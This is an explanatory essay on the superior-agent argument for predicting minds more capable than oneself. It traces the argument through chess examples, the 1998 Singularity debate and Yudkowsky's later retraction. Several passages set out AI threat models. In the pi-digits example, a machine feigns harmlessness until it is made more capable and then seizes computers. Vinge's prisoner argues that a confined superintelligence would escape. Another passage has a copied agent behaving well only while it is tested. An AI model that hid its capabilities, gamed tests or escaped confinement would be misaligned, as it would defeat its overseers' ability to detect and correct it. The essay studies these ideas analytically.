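# Predicting agents more capable than oneself: the superior-agent argument

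## What is the superior-agent argument?

The superior-agent argument is an inference about an agent (the *superior agent*) that is more capable than the person trying to predict it (the *modeller*). If the superior agent wants something, and the modeller can think of a good plan for getting it, then the agent should do at least as well as that plan. Philosophers were reasoning about chess computers in roughly this way by the early 1970s. Today the argument is common in debates about artificial intelligence, where people use it to forecast what a machine far cleverer than any human would do, and to dismiss forecasts in which the machine acts foolishly.

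The puzzle behind the argument is that a chess beginner cannot say what a champion will play, yet can say who will win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the puzzle more precise in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, by imagining a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess either man's next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. When he believes that Kasparov is better, he believes that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

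His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he wouldn't have got into the car unless he could predict where it would end up. To predict that, he only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The agent has goal G.
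2. In this domain, the agent is at least as capable as the modeller.
3. The modeller can see that plan Y serves G better than plan X.
4. So the agent will not choose X, unless the modeller has misjudged X or Y.

A common illustration is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It appears in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Someone claims that the machine would follow plan X and get M paperclips, and someone else thinks of plan Y, which seems to yield a larger number, N. Then either the machine won't follow X, or Y has a flaw nobody noticed, or X is better than it looks. This doesn't show that the machine will follow Y, because it may well do something that neither person has thought of.

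The inference works because the agent is also comparing X with Y. Suppose it can think of Y, judges both plans at least as accurately as the modeller does, and takes whichever it rates higher. If it chooses X, then it rates X above Y, and the modeller's opposite ranking is more likely to be wrong.

A prediction can also fail for other reasons. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a chess computer's move by asking what would be most rational given its goals, the rules and its information. When a prediction like that fails for a person, he observed, we first suppose that they hadn't heard or seen something, or that they care about something else, and only later doubt their rationality. So a modeller who watches a superior agent choose X anyway may have misjudged the plans, the goal, what the agent knew, or how capable it was. If he never questions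 its capability, he can't find out that he overrated it.

### What the words mean

An *agent* is anything that keeps a model of the world, updates it on new evidence, and chooses actions by their expected consequences. This is roughly the definition in Arbital's *Standard agent properties*. A chess program that searches ahead for winning lines is an agent, but a falling rock isn't. A *goal* is whatever the agent ranks outcomes by, however pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

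The outcome of a plan is rarely certain, so "serves G better" has to mean better on average. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the values to the agent of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: $EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, describes a machine that wants to cure cancer and must choose between research very likely to cure half of all cancers and research moderately likely to cure 90% of them. If, for illustration, those chances are 90% and 60%, and utility is the percentage of cancers cured, the expected utilities are 45 and 54, so the riskier research is better on average. If its chance of success were 50% instead, the two would tie.

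An agent calculates expected utility before it knows the outcome, so a good result doesn't show that the choice was good. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. The *Decision Theory FAQ* uses the battle to distinguish decisions that turn out right from decisions that were rational. A superior agent in Carl's place would probably not have attacked, and so would have missed the victory.

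A *domain* is the set of situations and options in which one compares capability. For example, a chessboard is one domain, and the whole physical world, where a player can also bribe the arbiter, is another.

*Capability* means capability relative to some modeller. According to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, computer chess was definitely weaker than human masters in 1986, though it could surprise them, and by 2006 it always won. Such comparisons don't require a single scale of intelligence. Bales points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that if there is only a set of distinct skills, some comparisons will be vague, but others, such as between humans and chickens, will still be decisive.

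An agent that is more capable overall can still be worse at particular judgements. The chess engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, against a human record of 2882. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human can easily see that it's a draw, but Stockfish scores it as clearly winning for White. A modeller who reasoned "Stockfish won't score this as a win for White, because even I can see it's a draw" would be wrong. The argument therefore requires the agent to be more capable at the particular plans or judgements being compared, which an impressive record doesn't guarantee. Arbital uses the term *efficiency* for capability without such gaps, relative to a given modeller.

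*Logical omniscience* is knowing everything that follows from what one believes. Anyone who had it and knew the rules of chess would know the best move in every position. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, predicts people by first assuming that they believe all the implications of their beliefs, then revising downward as the evidence requires. No real agent is logically omniscient or can evaluate every action open to it, except in very simple cases for the latter. The argument needs only an agent that does as well as the modeller, which is a much weaker requirement.

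### "It would find a way" and "it would not be that stupid"

Some people use the argument to predict that the agent will overcome any obstacle to its goal ("it would find a way"). Others use it to answer an objection or rebut someone's scenario ("it would not be that stupid").

The claim that a superior agent "would find a way" is best supported when the modeller already knows of a plan they expect to work. That plan sets a lower bound, because the agent should have one at least as good. Yudkowsky reasons like this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute he co-founded. He offers his own scenario for an AI defeating humanity as a "lower-bound model", so finding flaws in its details weakens the argument less than one might think, provided some plan of about that strength would still work.

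The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses historical figures as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could achieve. Its lower bound for a superintelligent persuader is Hitler, and its lower bound for a superintelligent programmer with internet access is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin who became a multibillionaire. These bounds are less secure than they look, because most of the many people who have tried to sway a crowd or launch a currency had little success. The famous cases show what is possible, but to say what an agent could *expect* to achieve, one would have to know how such attempts go on average, or know that the famous successes owed little to luck.

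Modellers also often say "it would find a way" when they have no plan in mind. The premises don't support that claim, because they compare the agent's choice with a plan the modeller can see. People usually offer an analogy instead. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century, who would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house because they lack the facts that make it work. The example rightly suggests that our failure to imagine a solution proves little. It gives some reason to expect unseen solutions in general, but rather less reason to expect one for any given problem. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats it as still an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

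The claim "It would not be that stupid" requires less of the modeller, who must have a better plan to point to but needn't believe that the agent will follow it. In an example from the *Superintelligence FAQ*, a machine's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can within a year. It can calculate a trillion on its own hardware, or it can spend a month trying to get control of a supercomputer two hundred times as fast. If it calculates nothing during that month and loses nothing else by failing, the attempt raises the expected number of digits whenever the chance of success is better than about 1 in 2,200. So one might predict that the machine would try to seize the supercomputer early. This might even seem reassuring, since people could then detect the behaviour by testing the machine while it was still weak.

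But if the machine tried to take over the computers and failed, its handlers would also probably reprogram it. Without the one-year deadline, it has a better plan, which is to calculate quietly, look harmless until its makers let it become more capable, and take over the computers then. Waiting is better than an early takeover attempt, which was itself better than working quietly with no further ambitions. Somebody may yet think of a plan that is better than waiting, so it's risky to name any plan as the one the agent *would* choose.

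The same reply can be used against predictions of doom. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with such a machine would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, answered that a machine that did this in something like our current society would likely doom itself as well. If so, a superior agent that needed to survive wouldn't kill everyone, at least until it could manage without people. The argument can't be used to predict how long that would take, because that depends on factories and power stations.

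### Actions, outcomes, beliefs and goals

How far the argument gets depends on what one is trying to predict.

When applied to actions, the argument mostly rules options out. A modeller can infer that the agent won't do X but usually can't say what it will do instead. If he could predict every move of a better player, he could play that well himself. One reason Dennett gave that his own method might fail was that he might be "not so good as the computer" at finding the best move.

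The beginner's confidence in Kasparov should be about the outcomes of his games. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the book calls predicting Stockfish's moves against you a "hard call" and predicting that it will beat you an "easy call". An easy call requires an assumption that the four-line argument leaves out, which is that the agent is stronger than whatever opposes it. A player at least as capable as a beginner might still lose to Mr. G, and an agent stronger than the modeller may still be far weaker than its opponent.

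The argument takes a slightly different form for *beliefs*. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence can't be expected to know the exact number, but nobody should expect to know in advance that its guess will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could do any reasoning that reveals the error and correct for it. The modeller therefore can't predict the direction of the agent's error. This assumes that the modeller has no private evidence, unlike a poor card player, who still knows his own hand better than an expert opponent does.

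The argument can't be used to work out an agent's goals, because G is one of its inputs. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can infer very little about what an agent wants from the fact that it is brilliant. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man could be an excellent planner even if this indifference is irrational.

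So the modeller has to learn about the agent's goals some other way, and Bostrom suggests three. The designers may have successfully given the agent a goal we know about, or the agent may be a copy of a human mind that has kept its motives. Failing both, we may still be able to predict some of its intermediate aims, because things like survival are useful for almost any final goal. This is *instrumental convergence*, and Bostrom expects predictions based on it to improve as agents become more intelligent, since they are more likely to notice what is useful to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea has at least an element of truth when applied to power, but that its predictive value may be limited, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without substantive information about its final goals.

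### Perfect tic-tac-toe

All of this assumes that superior intelligence has something to gain, and in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) it doesn't. There are 255,168 ways to play the game (Juul, *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*), and it ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Ordinary people can learn to play it perfectly, and the web comic xkcd once printed a complete map of the best moves in a single cartoon. A superintelligence would also play optimally, as Yudkowsky notes in *Superintelligent*, but it couldn't beat a human who did the same.

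In tic-tac-toe, the argument "It would find a way" fails because there is no way to force a win. "It would not be that stupid" still works, since a perfect player won't make a move that loses by force, and any competent human can predict this. But the modeller can't always predict which move the agent will make. All nine opening squares lead to a draw with correct play, so we can't infer from the agent's skill which one it will choose.

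The example has two limits. First, real opponents make mistakes. A column by Martin Gardner, reprinted as Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, explains that a machine may win more often by playing recklessly than by playing safe. A true master would study each novice to learn which errors he was likely to make, and that skill has no obvious ceiling. Second, the example considers only moves within the game. A player that can only draw there could win by acting outside it. Arbital describes one that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

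Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain *rich* if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because players can explore all of it. A domain that is far too complicated to explore can also fail to be rich. Arbital gives the example of a perfectly flat landscape with a single peak that no feasible search could reach. A very advanced agent might do no better there than a human.

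*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an article in Understanding AI, objects that chess is a poor model for what a superintelligence could do in the world. It suggests that battles and elections may be so complex that nobody, however intelligent, could perfectly understand and control them. The article still allows that AI could help win battles and sway elections, so it disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much more an agent could achieve with extra intelligence. That depends on how battles and elections work, and can't be inferred from the agent's intelligence alone.

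## What did early transhumanists say a superintelligence would do?

Many of the people who argued about superintelligent machines in the 1990s were transhumanists, who hoped technology would let humans overcome the limits of their bodies and minds. Some thought nobody could predict anything about a superintelligence. Others made quite detailed predictions, and one of them, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, was sure for several years that a superintelligence would do the right thing.

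### The opaque wall

The doubts about prediction came mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence. When he proposed another about an amplified human, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author who wants to show what a vastly cleverer character does has to think of it himself.

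Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, applied the same idea to the real future. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he called this event the Singularity because our old models would stop working there. He thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to notice the problem. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the unknowable millions of years away, but now even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

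Vinge distinguished minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are better. He called a human mind running a million times faster "weakly" superhuman. To illustrate how "strong superhumanity" would differ, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. He thought that strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that our ideas of good and evil wouldn't fit them because those ideas assume separate and fairly stable minds.

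Yet in the same essay Vinge confidently predicted that a confined superintelligence would escape. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your time, he thought, you would surely come up with a way out. (Ten such years would be about five minutes for your masters.) This is the claim that "it would find a way", with a fast human as the lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The bound is a bit shaky, since a prisoner in a good enough cell may have no way out however long he thinks. But Vinge made the prediction without knowing how the machine would escape, so even he thought that some of what a superintelligence would do could be predicted.

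In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vernor Vinge confined minds far beyond the human level to the fringes of the galaxy, so that the reader could follow the characters elsewhere. He called these godlike minds Powers. One hostile entity, the Blight, destroys all sentient cultures in its path, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. Members of the Extropians mailing list, where many transhumanists met, adopted the word and argued about what "the Powers" would want.

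### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and then anyone could join in on the Extropians list for two weeks.

Nick Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that we can't know much about the world after the Singularity, not just that we don't. If it were true, nobody would have reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. This doesn't prove the claim false, but it suggests that few people really believed it, because almost everyone in the debate had opinions about what to do.

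Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he thought it should be possible to predict some of their behaviour using economics. And because a superintelligence could remake the world to suit its values, anyone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would become. If it valued pleasure above all, for example, it would gradually rearrange the matter it controlled into whatever contains the most pleasure. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because it holds that the future has one possible track for each value that might win, and that once events are on a track they follow it to the end.

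These predictions require different amounts of knowledge about the machine. Predicting colonisation requires only instrumental convergence, since more matter and energy would serve many goals, though a machine whose goal was to finish one modest calculation and switch itself off might have little use for other stars. Predicting the end state requires knowing the goal itself. Bostrom proposed guessing it from what influential people would value when they built the machine. He mentioned that the machine might end up with other values by accident, but only through a serious mistake. Much of today's alignment work starts from the worry that such mistakes are easy to make.

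He thought we could predict a lot of what posthumans would do without being able to picture the result. We might be unable to calculate which physical structure holds the most pleasure, and we certainly couldn't imagine what it would be like to be that structure. In this sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

Hanson thought Vinge was wrong to say that we would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand us. The analogy assumes that no mind can understand one far more capable than itself. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have language, general reasoning, and sciences devoted to minds, so we can already understand a good deal about many kinds of possible minds, including ones more capable than ours. If understanding a new mind required concepts we lack, Hanson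 saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, went further, suggesting that an open-minded human could understand anything a Power did, given time and data. Hanson thought our vision of the future fades into a "fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

Hanson seems to be right about the goldfish, but someone can understand exactly how a chess engine works and still not know which move it will play.

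Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, compared our knowledge of posthumans to insects' knowledge of people. Insects presumably understand nothing, but a butterfly has a model of its world in the sense that it finds flowers and avoids predators. It treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is reasonable because people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, living off us without knowing what we think. Finney therefore expected that we could predict the simple things about posthumans that matter to us, even if we couldn't understand most of their mental life.

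The comparison is less reassuring because of how insects got their models. Natural selection produced these models over a vast number of encounters with large animals, in which the badly adapted insects died. That process can't prepare insects for anything new, such as insecticide. Nobody in 1998 had met a superintelligence, so people would have to predict the first one by reasoning about it, and the example of insects doesn't show how well such reasoning works.

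Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropian movement, based his predictions almost entirely on the limits a superintelligence would face from the outside world. He thought that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would have to wait for the results of experiments. It would therefore work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it, so More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure anyway. As with battles and elections, this disagreement is about how much outside conditions limit a more capable agent. The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for firmer limits, such as the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

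Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, complained that people ended all further inquiry by announcing that we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He compared this to believers saying "It is the Will of God". Hanson quoted the remark and asked Vinge to rebuke those of his fans who scolded others for trying to predict.

Vinge conceded some points and restated his view as two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed picture had grown more plausible to him. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human, but would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a huge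 amount of activity beneath it. His own intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He agreed, though, that people should keep speculating, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list, accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable" and found the new wording hard to object to. The remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines. The new wording is hard to object to partly because it rules out little. Someone told that progress will be "less understandable" still doesn't know which of Bostrom's predictions to give up.

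### Yudkowsky's case for building it

Yudkowsky, still a teenager, was one of the thirteen commenters. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled that he had come across the Singularity in a library copy of one of Vinge's books and immediately knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge that we couldn't comprehend the inner workings of a superintelligence. He thought most people who tried to describe life after the Singularity were cheating without knowing it, because they imagined the present world with one change and kept everything else the same. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) proposed a test: you must be able to explain your argument to a "blank-slate AI", which shares none of your assumptions. It's a good test. For instance, it rules out the old stereotype that anyone who attains great wisdom withdraws from the world and helps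 only those who ask, because nobody could derive that from scratch, even though some sages in stories behave this way.

Yudkowsky then asked which goals a superintelligence would have. He divided goals into arbitrary ones, which evolution or a programmer simply put there, and rational ones, whose justification a mind could find for itself. He was thinking of a *seed AI*, which improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own program. If an arbitrary goal faded out at even one stage, nothing would bring it back. A rational goal fits with everything else the mind knows, and each improvement should reinforce it. He thought there was an 85% chance that, at least in a seed AI humans could design, there was a point past which rational goals were certain to win out over arbitrary ones. Even if there was no such point, he thought they were nearly certain to win out in practice.

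With enough rewrites, small risks do add up. If an arbitrary goal had a 1% chance of disappearing in each rewrite, independently of the others, it would have less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred of them ($0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$). But the machine is doing the rewriting. If it wants park benches, it can see that a successor that didn't want them would build fewer, so it has every reason to check that its successor still wants them. Bostrom had used the same example in his comment, where he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. He also thought a superintelligence wouldn't change its most fundamental values.

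In his own comment, Yudkowsky concluded that we should create superintelligences. He couldn't work out what the ultimate good was, and they would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it, and better equipped to bring it about. He answered objections in advance by saying that "Any counterargument, if rational, will also be deduced" by the superintelligences. If the Singularity was evil, he argued, they would find that out and reform, leave, or shut themselves down. If they exterminated us, it would be for reasons so compelling that we would agree with them if we were as intelligent as they were.

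Part of this answer is the superior-agent argument, which is sound, but a plan is flawed only relative to some goal. Suppose someone objects that turning the Earth into park benches would kill everybody. The superintelligence can deduce that as easily as the objector can, but it will drop the plan only if it cares about people or still needs them. So the answer works only if the superintelligence already wants to do what is right, which is what Yudkowsky was supposed to show.

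Yudkowsky admitted to assuming that "questions of morality are questions of truth". That assumption alone doesn't support his conclusion, because a machine might discover the truth about morality and ignore it, much as someone can know all about wine without wanting any. He also needed the premise that any mind that works out what is right will be moved to do it. Some philosophers have defended views like this, at least for fully rational minds, but Yudkowsky more or less took it for granted.

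The premise didn't even guarantee that we would survive. In *Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers will be ethical", but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that our prospects depended on whether a superintelligence would need our atoms, whether it would value us, and whether it would upgrade us by force. If it needed the atoms and didn't value us, we would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all these questions and admitted that he didn't have "the vaguest idea". Yet he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of the various outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%. His dedication therefore can't have depended much on predictions about how a superintelligence would treat us.

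The premise affected Yudkowsky's engineering advice. If intelligence supplies the right goal, a programmer who puts in a different one can only do harm, so he warned people not to try it. He also listed sixteen ways in which human life might continue in some form after superintelligence arrived. One was that superintelligences might have arbitrary goals after all, perhaps ones that humans had programmed. He rated this "very slightly plausible", the same rating he gave to the possibility that the machines would take our bodies apart for their atoms but our immortal souls would survive.

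Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and thought this was a reason to be careful. He observed that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both good and inevitable, and have succeeded whether or not it was true.

Yudkowsky also had an argument for haste that didn't require the machines to be good. In March 1999 a list member called den Otter argued that any Power other than oneself would be completely unpredictable, so a rational person should delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on the list, in *Re*, that if only one human could ever do this, nobody's chance of being that human could exceed one in a hundred. He added that delay would make a devastating war more likely. He concluded that it was better to build an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.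 On these figures, a 2% chance of a benevolent machine would be enough. But he left out delaying to learn how to make the machine benevolent, which is roughly what he later chose.

### The retraction

Yudkowsky gave up his 1990s position in late 2002, after a period of patching it, and explained why in a series of essays in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs the old case for building a superintelligence as a calculation of expected utility. Either life has some meaning or it has none. If it has none, all outcomes are equally good and the possibility drops out of the calculation, so we should act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover what it is, so we need a superintelligence to discover it. On this argument, anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe us out must think either that wiping us out is right, or that nothing is right or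 wrong, in which case there's nothing wrong with building it.

The cancelling step is fine as far as it goes. Let $p$ be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let $D$ be how much better it would then be to build the machine than not to. The expected advantage of building it is

$$p\,D+(1-p)\cdot 0=p\,D.$$

The chance that life is meaningless brings this number closer to zero but doesn't change its sign, so the decision depends on whether $D$ is positive. If $q$ is the chance that the machine does what is valuable, $B$ the benefit if it does, and $L$ the loss if it doesn't, then $D=qB-(1-q)L$. The young Yudkowsky in effect set $q$ to 1. If $q$ were 10%, building the machine would be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than nine times the loss, and the loss might include everyone's life. His dilemma for objectors also left out the case they were worried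 about, in which wiping us out is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

Yudkowsky traces the mistake to his idea of "should". He had thought of it as a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that derived a "should" would be bound by it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he describes the flaw as treating a "universally compelling argument" and "right" as the same thing. Even an argument that compelled every possible mind might compel them to do something no human would call right.

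He wrote these accounts from memory and said he couldn't bear to reread his old work. In the 1998 comment, he came closer to seeing the problem than he later acknowledged. He mentioned the possibility that morality is arbitrary and depends on the observer, in which case, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong". He went ahead because he had decided that rational goals, even hypothetical ones, took precedence over arbitrary ones.

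Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. The effect had no mind and hadn't evolved, but he came to call it, human intelligence and natural selection *optimization processes*, each of which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Under this description, intelligence can steer towards any region, which is in effect the orthogonality thesis.

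He now saw that his 1997 design, if it was coherent enough to do anything, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is another example of instrumental convergence, since a machine that had not yet discovered its goal would presumably keep collecting tools.

Yudkowsky, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, adds that he had never really believed the project could fail. He accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone first, but he assumed that if humanity lasted long enough to build an AI, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". This is a version of "it would not be that stupid". A superintelligence probably would be good at protecting whatever goal it had, but that doesn't help us if the goal is wrong. He realised that all his careful arguments for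 going ahead at full speed could seem excellent and everyone could still die. He decided he should have refused to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

Most of the lessons Yudkowsky draws are about rigour, such as not relying on a best guess when the stakes are this high, and attacking one's own position as hard as other people's. A more specific lesson for predicting a superior mind is not to infer its goal from its intelligence. His test from 1998 would have exposed the error. In it, you try to explain to a blank-slate AI why it shouldn't kill people. You might convince it that killing people is wrong, if such a thing can be proved. But to conclude that it won't kill anyone, you would also have to assume that it wants to avoid doing wrong, and a blank slate doesn't want anything yet.

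## Can a less capable mind predict a more capable one's actions?

Even a modeller who knows what a superior agent wants may be unable to predict exactly what it will do next. Anyone who knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't know all its moves in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this argument to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than he does therefore can't foresee all its moves without a computer's help.

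### The copying argument as a proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the copying argument into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

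Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a more capable system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. This rules out only a perfect record, and he accepts that people could still do better than chance. Someone with a 90% chance of guessing each of a champion's moves would have only about a 1.5% chance of guessing forty in a row ($0.9^{40}\approx 0.015$, if the misses are independent). The misses would probably include the moves that make the champion so strong.

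Step 3 is too strong. I can predict what a superintelligence would answer if someone sincerely asked it for seven times eight, even though I'm not a superintelligence. Matching an agent on some decisions shows only that the predictor is as good as the agent on those decisions, so the proof needs a predictor who succeeds throughout the domain where the agent is superior. Arbital's version avoids the problem by leaving out domains simple enough for perfect play.

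Step 2 can fail as well. The prediction has to arrive in time to be useful, and the predictor has to be able and willing to take the predicted action. In the comments on *more on predicting agents*, an online forum post, a reader imagines that Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do, but each thinks their own way is better. If Bob's way is worse, he can predict a more capable agent perfectly and still do worse than her. The copying argument shows that a perfect predictor *could* do as well as the agent if he trusted its judgement over his own.

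Conversely, a surprising move is not in itself a sign of a superior mind. A random number generator is unpredictable without being clever, and a good rock-paper-scissors player may choose at random on purpose. Arbital points out that a program can also surprise people by searching among options they rarely consider, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

### Running the program

As a reader of Arbital's entry objected, someone with enough time could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict every move. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person who got through one a minute without stopping would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. But anyone who could do this could also play as well as Deep Blue, so the objection doesn't refute the copying argument. He still couldn't predict the moves unaided during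 the game.

A second computer makes it much quicker to predict a game-playing program's move. If the program uses no randomness, the modeller can give a copy the same position and computing resources and see what it plays. An agent that acts in the wider world is harder to copy because the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and some of those inputs, such as next month's emails, don't exist yet. A capable agent might also notice that it is the copy and behave well until the test is over.

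Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell from the code of every program whether it will show a given nontrivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output. But an engineer usually deals with just one program, and may be able to prove a lot about it, for instance that it never makes an illegal move. The theorem also has little to do with superior intelligence, since it applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, and a superintelligence couldn't get round it either.

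Often the modeller only needs to predict some of the agent's choices. If a champion's king is in check and there is only one legal reply, any beginner who knows the rules can predict the next move. Many chess programs take their opening moves from a stored list, and a beginner who has read the list can predict those moves without knowing why they are good. He could play the opening well by copying them, but he would lose once he had to choose his own moves.

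*More on predicting agents* has a toy model of this kind of knowledge. The agent's behaviour follows a polynomial of degree $k$, and the predictor can only form polynomials up to degree $j$. If $j$ is at least $k$, the predictor can predict the agent perfectly after enough observations. If $j$ is smaller, the predictions will mostly be wrong. But the degree measures how complicated the behaviour is, not how well it serves the agent's goals, so a highly capable agent with simple habits could be easy to predict.

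A modeller may also recognise a good move that he couldn't have found, but this usually doesn't let him predict it. A chess position usually offers only a few dozen legal moves, so if he could tell the best one on sight, he could find it by checking each in turn, and would already be as strong as the champion. More often he recognises the best move only after someone has explained it or it has worked.

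When there are too many options to check one by one, someone who can recognise a solution may still be unable to find one. A mathematician can check a hundred-page proof line by line, but can't find one by reading every possible hundred-page text. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether finding solutions is much harder than checking them. It is still open, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

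### Following without understanding

In 1998, Damien Sullivan used much the same pencil-and-paper idea to argue that humans could understand anything a superintelligence did. A *universal computer* can run any program, given enough time and storage, and a person with a pencil and enough paper seems to qualify. Sullivan granted that a superintelligence might think faster and hold more in mind at once, but he compared this to one computer having more memory than another. He saw no reason to think that anything differed from us in kind, the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

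Yudkowsky replied that this was "flat wrong" as mathematics. He imagined a computation whose output no machine with fewer than a quintillion ($10^{18}$) internal states could produce. A person with unlimited paper could follow it step by step. But the brain has only about $10^{14}$ synapses, so each synapse would have to account for ten thousand states to represent the whole process. The person would see only tiny pieces of the process and never understand what it was doing overall. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought that if he simulated all of another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts. Even a short program might be incomprehensible if too many of its properties interacted.

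Sullivan's pencil is enough for prediction. Someone who accurately simulated your neurons and muscles could predict that your arm was about to move without knowing why. Yudkowsky is right that this isn't understanding, but Sullivan had already conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for us to hold in mind. They disagree mainly about whether to call that a difference in kind.

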